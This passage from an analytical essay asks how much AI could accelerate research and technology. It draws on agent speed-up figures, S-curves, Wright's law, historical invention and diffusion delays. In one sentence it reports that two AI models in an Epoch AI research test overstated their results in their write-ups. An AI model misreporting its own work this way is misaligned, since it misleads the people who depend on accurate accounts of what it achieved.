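These speed-ups are only a rough guide. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. Checking an agent's work also takes time, which would lower the figures. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, but an agent that needs help once can still save most of a day.

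OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do as much research as 100 without them, agents multiply the team's research effort by about 1.7, close to the table's figures for ordinary tasks. With λ at 0.75, discoveries would come about 1.5 times as fast (own calculations). But the researchers didn't have to act on their answers, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

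The use of agents is growing much faster than their success rate. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company had much more computing power by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase. In its first report on the subject, in September, OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

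*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI models can invent a better training method, which is much harder than monitoring a training run. The researchers asked models to find a technique as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the published technique and could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the technique, did better but did not fully match it.

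Epoch AI tested only one technique, which people had published because it worked. Nobody knows how many human teams with the same budget would have matched that technique, so the test may be harder than a good researcher's everyday work. The result still suggests that skill at solving precisely stated mathematical problems doesn't automatically carry over to research in which the problem is vague and every test costs money. Such measurements also go out of date quickly. In November, the testing organisation METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

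*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses such evidence to test whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Each one-point rise in the score must make AI researchers at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without extra chips or staff. The economists estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use, based on reports of how much agents help engineers. Below 15%, AI still speeds up research, but the gains fade unless companies keep adding computing power or people. The estimate is rough and the gain per point has been rising, so the economists don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

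They also distinguish narrow from broad abilities. An AI system could become much better at improving AI software while getting better only slowly at tasks in the rest of the economy. The pace of AI research would then be a poor guide to how fast technology overall advances.

### Software and engineering

Some of the largest visible speed-ups have been in programming. Genewein and colleagues cite the use of AI to translate Bun, a software tool of about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A team of 20 programmers, each assumed to write 100 lines a day, would need about a year, so the translation was roughly 25 times as fast (own calculation). The task suited AI unusually well because the old program already defined what the new one had to do.

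Maintaining a large product is messier. OpenAI uses agents to investigate changes that slow ChatGPT down. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) combines the company's figures with an exclusive report by the technology site VentureBeat, covering just over three months.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Investigations | over 1,700 |
| Cause found | over 600 |
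| Fix proposed | about 400 |
| Fix shipped that drew on or matched an agent's suggestion | about 50 |
| Fix shipped exactly as the agent wrote it | about 15 |

Agents found the cause in more than a third of cases, but engineers used only about one in 27 of the proposed fixes unchanged. Some fixes may still be waiting for review, and a correct diagnosis saves engineers time even if they don't use the agent's fix. Neither source reports how much faster ChatGPT became. Still, the figures show how a large gain at one stage can shrink before it reaches users, even at a company that has strong reasons to use its own tools well and can change its product without rebuilding a factory.

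In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task. A person still has to do the rest, so AI could save anywhere from most of the time the job takes to none of it. Hong and colleagues think AI's economic effects are growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

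Outside software, measured speed-ups of whole projects are much smaller, such as the 25% that Roche reports for one cancer drug candidate.

### More papers or more progress?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study across science as a whole, covering 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Hao and co-authors used a language model to identify papers that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less.

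The threefold difference in papers does not show that AI tripled the pace of research, because productive, well-funded scientists may have adopted AI sooner and would have published more anyway. Most of the papers also predate the agents of 2026, so the AI they used mainly found patterns in data. Hao and co-authors suggest that AI draws researchers towards established topics with plenty of data, which would explain the narrowing. That matters for technology because new fields usually start with little data.

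Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that more research output could reduce progress. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet the measures of progress they review stayed level or fell. In a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries of the 1980s about as highly as those of the 1910s. Of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970, 90% were from the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015.

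Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation starts with scientists' limited attention. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, so when the number of papers grows, readers fall back on well-known work. Original papers are then less likely to be read, and ambitious researchers choose safer topics. Universities strengthen the effect by rewarding the number of publications, which is easy to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare adding AI to adding lanes to a road where a toll booth causes the delay.

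They think errors make matters worse, and report that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before today's language models. Another review found that none of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI had produced a clinically useful tool. Accurate predictions can also lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions well by adding ever more circles to their model, and better software for adding circles would not have led them to discover that the Earth orbits the Sun.

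But progress per paper could also have declined because the easiest discoveries have already been made, in which case more effort still helps and progress would have been slower without it. Narayanan and Kapoor find this explanation unconvincing because new fields keep opening up with easy discoveries of their own, but they accept that it may explain part of the slowdown within fields. The measures of progress are also weak. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one measure, which uses citations to identify disruptive papers, does not count AlphaFold as disruptive. The Nobel figures could mean only that committees now take longer to recognise a discovery.

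The results in mathematics address the worry about errors more directly. Once Lean has checked a proof, publishing more papers cannot hide a mistake in it, and the number of famous problems solved tracks progress more closely than the number of papers. The worry about attention remains, because someone has to read hundreds of new proofs to learn anything general from them. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, makes much the same complaint about rewards as Narayanan and Kapoor. She describes AI as "doping" in a profession that already valued productivity over substance.

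AI can also read papers, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use it to find errors in published work. They think AI could help if journals and funders reward checking. If AI systems eventually do most of the thinking, the limit on how many papers a person can read would matter less for discovery, but it would still matter wherever people must decide what to fund, build or approve. Most laboratory sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so checking a surprising result usually means repeating the experiment.

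### What productivity statistics could show

If technology were already advancing ten times as fast as usual, total factor productivity would rise by about 13% in a year instead of 1.25%. A change that large would be obvious, and it hasn't happened. A doubling would be much harder to see. It would raise annual growth by 1.25 percentage points, to 2.5%, and recessions, recoveries and later revisions can move the figure by that much in an ordinary year. If such disturbances typically amount to 1.5 percentage points, economists would need about six years of data to be fairly confident that growth had doubled (own calculation).

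Most of the results in mathematics also arrived in the second half of 2026, so no annual figure can cover them until the year is over. Even complete data would show little effect. Suppose mathematics accounted for 1% of all technological progress and companies could use every theorem at once. A pace of 68 in mathematics would then raise the overall pace to 1.67, and six months of it would add about 0.4% to TFP (own calculation). Any real effect would be smaller and later, because companies must first turn a theorem into a product, and past inventions often took decades to affect productivity.

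The lack of a jump is therefore strong evidence that no huge speed-up has reached the economy yet. It barely counts against the forecasts of Amodei or of MacAskill and Moorhouse, which are about what happens once AI can do nearly all of the thinking in research. It would count more if there were still no jump several years after AI reached that level.

Prices of individual technologies should reflect faster progress sooner than total factor productivity (TFP) does. If technology advanced by ten years' worth of normal progress each year, solar panels would get about two-thirds cheaper in a year instead of the usual 10% or so (own calculation), so the change would be noticeable without six years of data.

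## Does progress slow as each technology nears its limits?

Solar panels could not get two-thirds cheaper every year for long, because they cannot cost less than the materials in them. Every technology has limits of this kind. According to a common theory, performance follows an S-curve as it approaches them, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The simplest version is the logistic formula:

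performance = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the limit, t is the year, m is the year in which the technology reaches half its limit, and k sets the speed. The formula implies that

yearly growth rate = k × (1 − performance ÷ L)

Growth therefore slows as the gap to the limit shrinks. If a technology takes 40 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its limit, it improves by about 10% a year at the start and 1% a year at the end. The next 22 years would raise its performance by only 10% in total (own calculations).

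At a pace of 10, the same climb would take four years, and at a pace of 100, less than five months. Further progress would then depend on a different technology with a higher limit. A limit is stricter than fishing out, which makes further gains harder but not impossible.

Progress on a technology can also slow for reasons unrelated to physics. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) mention in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* that companies may move their investment to an alternative. If so, a large supply of AI researchers could resume work on the original technology.

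### How much room chips and AI software have left

The energy efficiency of chips has an unusually well-defined limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts today's AI chips at about 10^13 calculations per joule. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current approach to making chips could improve this about 200-fold.

A more distant limit comes from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. This allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. A calculation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more, so Forethought assumes 10 erasures per calculation. That gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, three million times today's figure.

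The table shows how soon chips would reach 90% of each limit if their efficiency followed a logistic curve, doubling every two years at first (own calculations).

| Limit | Room left | Ordinary pace | Pace of 10 | Pace of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current approach to chips | 200-fold | 22 years | 2 years | 11 weeks |
| Landauer's limit | 3-million-fold | 49 years | 5 years | 6 months |

On this measure, less than a century of ordinary progress is left to compress into a year. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go further.

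The limit for AI software is much harder to estimate. Forethought starts from the figure, also used by MacAskill and Moorhouse, that AI models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. It then multiplies this by between 10^4 and 10^10 because brains are not the best possible learners. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and evolution had to work with biological materials. This puts the limit at between 10^9 and 10^15 times the learning efficiency of current AI models, with a midpoint of 10^12.

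These figures are very uncertain. The size of the gap depends on a 2025 guess about how much computation GPT-6 would need, and on the assumption that one calculation in a computer is as useful as one in a brain. Forethought calls the work a rough research note. Forethought's companion essay, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), gives the exponent as 13 in its summary and 12 in its main text.

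At the rates of software progress given earlier, between 2.5-fold and 10-fold a year, a 10^12-fold improvement would take 12 to 30 years. At a pace of 100, AI software would use up this room for improvement within four months. But if the improvement raised research effort 10^12-fold and nothing else held research back, the growth equation would give about 700 years of ordinary progress in technology as a whole, or between 530 and 880 years across Forethought's range (own calculations). The limits of AI software therefore do not rule out centuries of progress in other technologies.

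### Do technologies really follow S-curves?

Sood and colleagues tested the theory on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, screens and car batteries. For each technology they recorded, in some cases over more than a century, the best performance of any product on sale, such as the light a bulb gives per watt. They held back the last five years of data and tested how well different formulas predicted those years.

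| Prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Flat periods followed by sudden steps | 0.20 |
| No improvement at all | 0.24 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 |
| Steady exponential growth | 0.45 |

Their own formula, in which performance stays flat for a while and then jumps, did best. Assuming no improvement at all also did better than all three S-curves they tried. The average time between jumps was almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs and 15 months for magnetic storage.

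But five years is a short test for technologies that change so rarely. The method also partly causes the flat periods, because a laboratory can make progress for years before a company sells a better product. The results show that S-curves predict the next few years poorly, but they are weaker evidence on whether limits eventually slow a technology down.

Studies that cover longer periods tend to find steady exponential improvement. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found that the costs of 53 technologies tended to fall by a roughly constant percentage a year, with random disturbances that carried over into later years. A run of years of slow progress can therefore look like the top of an S-curve even when the long-term trend has not changed.

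*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) argues that S-curves fit such data over short periods but not in the long run. It cites Rebecca Henderson's study of optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on chips. Lithography's performance seemed to be levelling off, but the slowdown did not last.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on what counts as one technology. Screens kept improving after cathode-ray tubes stopped, so a researcher who tracks one type of screen will see more levelling off than one who tracks the best screen of any type. Long data series also over-represent technologies that kept improving, since people stop collecting data on those that fail. Even a steady trend cannot continue past a physical limit.

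### Where the next curve comes from

Computing has improved exponentially for decades because new technologies took over as old ones slowed. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as the sum of many S-curves, each from a different innovation. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* also treats S-curves as compatible with the long-term trend.

A faster pace can therefore last only if new generations of a technology also start sooner. Suppose a new generation begins every 20 years and ends up ten times as good as the last. If AI researchers perfected each generation within weeks, but new ones still began every 20 years, performance would jump and then stay flat until the next generation arrived. Over several centuries, the average pace would remain close to 1. To sustain a pace of 100, a new generation would have to begin about every ten weeks (own calculation).

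New technologies have often appeared long before they could match the older ones they replaced. In the data of Sood and colleagues, liquid-crystal screens date from 1967 but did not match the resolution of cathode-ray tubes until 1996. Cathode-ray tubes then moved ahead again for a few years, until liquid-crystal screens passed them for good in 2001. If progress were 100 times faster, those first 29 years would shrink to about three and a half months. It is easier to imagine design work speeding up that much than the development of new materials and production equipment.

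Progress in chips also depends on new tools. Forethought points out that better extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, help only after they have been built and installed in a factory. Basic materials science can take much longer to reach a product. Forethought expects AI to shorten these delays as it improves, and thinks basic materials science contributes less to progress than chip design and lithography research.

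AI researchers could also work on the next ten generations of a technology at once instead of waiting for the current one to slow down. As with chains of medical discoveries, this would help less where engineers need the products of one generation to build the next.

### Some technologies improve a hundred times as fast as others

Singh and colleagues estimated improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, which together cover 97% of the US patents they examined. Only about 30 technologies had good measurements of performance over time. Among those, the technologies that improved faster tended to have patents that were more central to the citation network, meaning that they more often lay on the chains of citations connecting other inventions. Centrality had a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, so Singh and colleagues used it to predict the rates of the other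 technologies.

More than 80% of the technologies improve by less than 25% a year, and more than 60% by less than 12.5%. The rates range from 1.9% for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. The published version of the study gives a similar range, from 2% to 216%, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

The last column of the table shows how much better each technology would be after another century at its estimated rate (own calculations).

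| Technology | Improvement per year | After a century |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | about 10^15 times |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 265,000 times |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 4,600 times |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 950 times |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 540 times |
| Candles | 2.8% | 16 times |

Some of these gains are physically impossible on the most obvious measures. Petrol holds roughly 50 times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium-ion battery, and no chemical battery will hold 265,000 times as much. A century of progress in energy storage would have to include other ways of storing energy, or improvements in other qualities, such as price and lifespan.

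Limits matter less when progress is measured by something like total factor productivity (TFP), because a century of progress is then only about a 2.7-fold gain. An economy could achieve that even if many existing technologies stopped improving, as long as new ones raised productivity instead.

Nearly all of the fastest-improving technologies depend on software. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because programmers build software from parts that interact little, so they can improve one part without redesigning the rest. In a machine whose parts all affect each other, one improvement can force many other changes. AI may therefore speed up progress in software much more than in engines, even if it is equally good at designing both.

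The number of patents in a field explains only about 2% of the differences in improvement rates. Singh and colleagues conclude that ideas from other fields matter more than the effort spent within one. If so, AI might help each field more by advancing all of them at once than by concentrating the same effort on a few.

But the comparison does not show that extra research has no effect. People may file many patents in a field because its problems are hard and valuable, and progress there might have been even slower with less research. A field can also need far more researchers just to keep improving at the same rate, as happened with Moore's law.

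### Wright's law

Costs may depend on something that research alone cannot supply, which is experience of making the product. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described how aircraft became cheaper to build as manufacturers made more of them. In the general form now known as Wright's law,

cost per unit = a × (total units made so far)^(−b)

The constant a sets the starting cost, and b determines how much the cost of a unit falls each time the total doubles. If b is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% with each doubling.

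Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law and five other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For various past dates, they used the data available at the time to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. One of the other formulas was a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production.

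Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose the total number of units made doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%. Costs then fall by about 7% a year, which fits Moore's law perfectly if you look only at cost over time. Nagy and colleagues found this pattern in most of their data.

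However, if AI sped up research but not production, the two laws would give different results. If the years in Moore's law stand for years of research, making research a hundred times as fast would make costs fall a hundred times as fast. Under Wright's law, costs would fall no faster than before.

In the example above, a century of ordinary progress means 33 doublings and a 1,700-fold fall in cost. To achieve that in one year, factories would have to make about ten billion times as many units as they had made in all previous history. Even a decade of progress in one year would require nine times as many (own calculations).

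The strict version of Wright's law is probably wrong, because falling costs also lead people to buy more, and better research can lower costs while production grows. The Second World War helps separate these causes, because governments ordered far more equipment for reasons unrelated to its price. A study of wartime costs by François Lafond and others, cited by Singh and colleagues, found that growing experience and a separate trend over time contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs.

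If all of that separate time trend came from research, and the two effects simply added up, a hundredfold speedup in research with no change in production would still cut costs about 50 times as fast as usual (own calculation). Both assumptions are generous, because the time trend could include better management or cheaper materials, and without new experience from the factory, research might run out of improvements to make.

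### Could better minds learn more from each unit?

An AI system could record every fault on a production line, compare it with faults in thousands of other factories and work out the cause, whereas a human team might need to see the same fault many times to do so. It could also catch mistakes by calculation before anyone built the product. Learning ten times as much from every unit, including those already made, would have the same effect as a tenfold rise in total production. In the example, costs would roughly halve once and then fall at their usual rate.

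The gain would be much larger if AI increased the saving from every future doubling. If each doubling cut costs by 50% instead of 20%, the 1,700-fold fall in cost would take about 11 doublings instead of 33. Factories would still have to make about 1,700 times as many units as in all previous history (own calculations). No data can yet show whether AI would have this effect, because people did nearly all the learning in the historical records.

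Learning also explains only part of the fall in costs. Nagy and colleagues found that a formula based on yearly production alone, which reflects the savings from larger factories, forecast costs only somewhat less accurately than Wright's law. An AI system could design a larger factory in minutes, but the savings would begin only once the factory was running.

Research has more influence over the design itself. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright studied better ways to manufacture a fixed design, not new designs. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee on technologies that improved rapidly before anyone produced them commercially. AI could therefore replace an expensive design with one that is cheaper from the first unit, even though the manufacturer would have little experience making it.

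## How fast have new technologies appeared and spread in the past?

Individual technologies improve by anywhere from 2% to more than 200% a year, but together they have produced very steady economic growth. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) shows that US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, an almost 20-fold rise. On the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Timothy Taylor points out that the Great Depression and the Second World War stand out on a chart of these incomes, while electricity, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet do not.

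Jones offers the pessimistic explanation that growth would have slowed without these inventions. If so, AI might be only the latest great idea needed to keep growth at 2%. But in his abstract he calls faster growth from automated intelligence "distinctly possible".

World output probably grew by 0.1% to 0.2% a year in the centuries before the industrial revolution and by 2% to 3% a year afterwards, roughly 10 to 20 times as fast. The early figures are educated guesses, and much of the growth came from rising population. A second speedup of the same size would bring a century of progress in five to ten years. Reaching a century of progress per year would take almost two such speedups in a row.

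The industrial revolution was also slow by the standards of these forecasts. Around 1820, half a century after James Watt patented his improved steam engine, British income per person was still growing by only about 0.5% a year.

### Two readings of the record

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debate whether AI that can do most or all human work would cause another break in the growth trend. They define explosive growth as growth at least ten times the average of the past century, lasting at least ten years. Clancy calculates that the minimum would bring about 90 years of progress in a decade, or about 9 years of progress per year. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability on growth near the minimum.

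Besiroglu thinks acceleration is the normal pattern. Growth probably sped up when people took up farming, and again when they industrialized. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed a larger population. This feedback loop weakened in the twentieth century because population could not grow fast enough to sustain it. Besiroglu attributes this to biological limits on reproduction, though the more usual explanation is that richer families chose to have fewer children. AI systems could restart the loop, since companies can build computers much faster than people can raise children.

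Clancy replies that automation is old too. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the people who did calculations by hand. The workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, rising wages made further automation more profitable, and growth stayed the same. He also notes that people don't usually attribute the earlier accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence.

Besiroglu answers that each earlier machine automated a small part of production and required expensive changes around it, whereas a sufficiently general AI could take over many tasks at once. He also mentions East Asian economies that grew by more than 10% a year. Their growth shows how quickly a country can put technology to use, but they mostly adopted existing technology from elsewhere.

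The 150 steady years are weaker evidence against a speed-up than they seem, because people still did nearly all the thinking in research. Clancy's better argument is that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow AI down, including crops that take a season to grow, jobs whose steps nobody has written down, and planning permission. He doesn't think any one of them would prevent explosive growth, but he expects them to add up. We can't tell from history whether he is right about AI, but we can see how long inventions were held up until others existed and how long people took to start using them.

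### Why inventions wait for other inventions

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 cases in which several people independently made the same discovery or invention at about the same time. At least six men claimed to have put electric motors on railways, according to a passage quoted by Kelly (2010). Ogburn and Thomas thought that once railways and electric motors existed, electric railways were bound to follow.

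In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy estimates that about 2% to 3% of scientific papers report a result that another group reached independently. Disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only 0.02% for US patents.

Multiple invention is far more common among famous inventions than among others. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. More than one inventor described or worked on 105 of them, and more than one succeeded or came close on 72. Important problems attract more people, who all work with the same materials and tools.

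More researchers would have made little difference to when the telephone was invented, since Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office only hours before Elisha Gray. They could make more difference to ordinary ideas. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing such an idea each year, Clancy calculates a 54% to 67% chance that nobody else will have published it after 20 years. AI could find many of these neglected ideas.

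Brian Potter has since used the AI model Claude to judge how much earlier people could have made a wide range of inventions. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most arrived fairly soon after they became possible, with exceptions including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. If that is right, long delays like the one Amodei describes for CRISPR are unusual among major inventions. But such judgments are difficult, and anyone who knows what happened may overestimate how necessary each earlier step was.

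Powered flight shows what the wait can involve.

| Year | Step | What it took besides ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1799 | George Cayley sketches an aircraft with fixed wings and separate propulsion | Very little |
| 1876 | Nikolaus Otto builds a four-stroke engine | Accurately machined parts and workshop trials |
| 1885 | Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach build a light petrol engine | Petrol, then a by-product of making lamp oil |
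| 1886 | Charles Hall and Paul Héroult find a cheap way to make aluminium | Plentiful electricity |
| 1891–1896 | Otto Lilienthal tests gliders | About 2,000 flights |
| 1901–1902 | The Wright brothers correct the wing data and learn to steer | Wind-tunnel tests and at least 700 glides |
| 1903 | The Wrights fly with an engine | A 12-horsepower engine with an aluminium body |

The first flight came 104 years after Cayley's central idea, so something other than the lack of that idea delayed it. Much more thinking in 1799 could have improved the theory of wings, identified a light engine as the missing part and ruled out many bad designs. But it could not have supplied oil refineries or power stations, which companies built for other customers. Clever engineers might have found ways around some of these gaps, since an aircraft doesn't strictly need aluminium, but they would still have had to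 build and test an engine.

The last part of the chain, the Wrights' own work, is easier to estimate. It took about four and a half years, during which they also ran a bicycle business. They spent about eight months at their test site and two months on their main wind-tunnel tests. If building took another four months, a full-time team that needed no time to think would have finished in 14 months, about four times as fast. To be a hundred times as fast, the team would have had to do all of this in 16 days (own calculations).

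Even when an invention is technically possible, it also needs a market, as The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* points out.

### Jumps of more than a century

Some measures of technology have moved forward by centuries all at once. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. It measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

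jump = improvement since the last record ÷ usual improvement per year − years since the last record

If a measure usually rises by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, AI Impacts compared percentage growth instead.

One study found 63 events that each put at least one trend more than ten years ahead of its earlier pace. Ten of them produced a jump of more than 100 years that clearly departed from the earlier trend.

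| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across | 351 |
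| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer elsewhere. Even in these trends, large, clear jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

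Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic. Grace (2020), who worked on the study, explains that ocean crossings tend to produce jumps because a vehicle can't set a speed record until it can make the whole crossing. The Wright brothers' aircraft was already about as fast as an ocean liner, but aircraft improved for another 16 years before one could fly across the Atlantic. The transatlantic speed record then reflected all those gains in speed at once.

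Jumps were also more common in single features, such as size, than in how well a product did its job. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never attracted enough passengers or cargo and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive energy.

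The number of years of progress a jump represents also depends on how slow progress was before it. Grace reports that explosives had become about four times as powerful over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful as the best earlier explosives, which is about 11 more doublings. At the earlier rate, that would have taken about 5,600 years (own calculation), close to AI Impacts' estimate. But few people would say that technology as a whole advanced by several millennia in 1945.

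A jump in one measure has little effect on the overall pace. If one of 100 equally important technologies makes a century of progress in a year while the others advance normally, the overall pace rises to about two years of progress per year, then returns to one.

Lasting changes in the rate of progress are therefore more relevant than single jumps. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Record superconducting temperatures rose about 14 times as fast after the discovery of the superconductor YBCO. The brightness of the most intense artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly thanks to lasers. That is about 130 times as fast (own calculation). Progress in a narrow field can therefore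 continue at more than 100 times its earlier rate for decades, in this case without visibly changing the growth of the whole economy.

### From invention to use

Even very useful inventions have taken decades to change how people work. The economic historian Paul David made electric motors the standard example in a 1990 article that compared them with computers. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. They reached half about two decades later.

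In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. They gained much more by giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But owners had little reason to abandon factories that still worked. An AI adviser might have suggested the better layout in 1882, saving years of trial and error, but owners would still have had to pay for the new buildings.

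Technologies also take time to reach other countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Records of first use are often missing, so they estimated each adoption date from how use of the technology grew later. An earlier version of the study (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) found that delays had been shrinking for two centuries. Japan and the fast-growing East Asian economies shortened their delays considerably as they caught up with richer countries.

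*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average delay of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
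| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues summarise the change as a fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The only two technologies in their data invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G, which average 7 and 2 years. These figures understate how long the newest technologies take to spread, because the data end in 2023 and leave out countries that had not yet adopted them. 4G could also spread quickly because phone companies already had towers and customers.

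Across all 31 technologies, the delay shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, so it halves about every 62 years. Extending that trend gives a delay of about 8 years for something invented in 2026 (own calculations). Solar power and electric cars suggest that physical products can take much longer, though this depends on which date is used for their invention. The 1973 date for electric cars refers to a General Motors prototype, but electric cars were already on the road in the nineteenth century.

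Generative AI has spread faster than any technology in the table. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the UN agency WIPO. Wide use has taken longer. Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption reaches record levels in 2025* estimates that 16.3% of the world's population used generative AI in the second half of 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release. Generative AI could spread this fast because people already had phones, computers and internet connections, whereas electricity could not spread until power stations were built.

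If new technologies always reach a country after the same delay, progress there starts later but is no slower. Suppose inventors make a century of ordinary progress every year, and each invention reaches the average country eight years late. After the first eight years, people there receive a century of new technology every year, though what they use stays 800 years of ordinary progress behind the latest inventions. Absorbing the technology would be harder than waiting for it, because each year they would have to install and learn to use what previously arrived over a century. Skipping some generations of technology would help. Fink and colleagues note that many developing countries adopted mobile phones without first building full landline networks.

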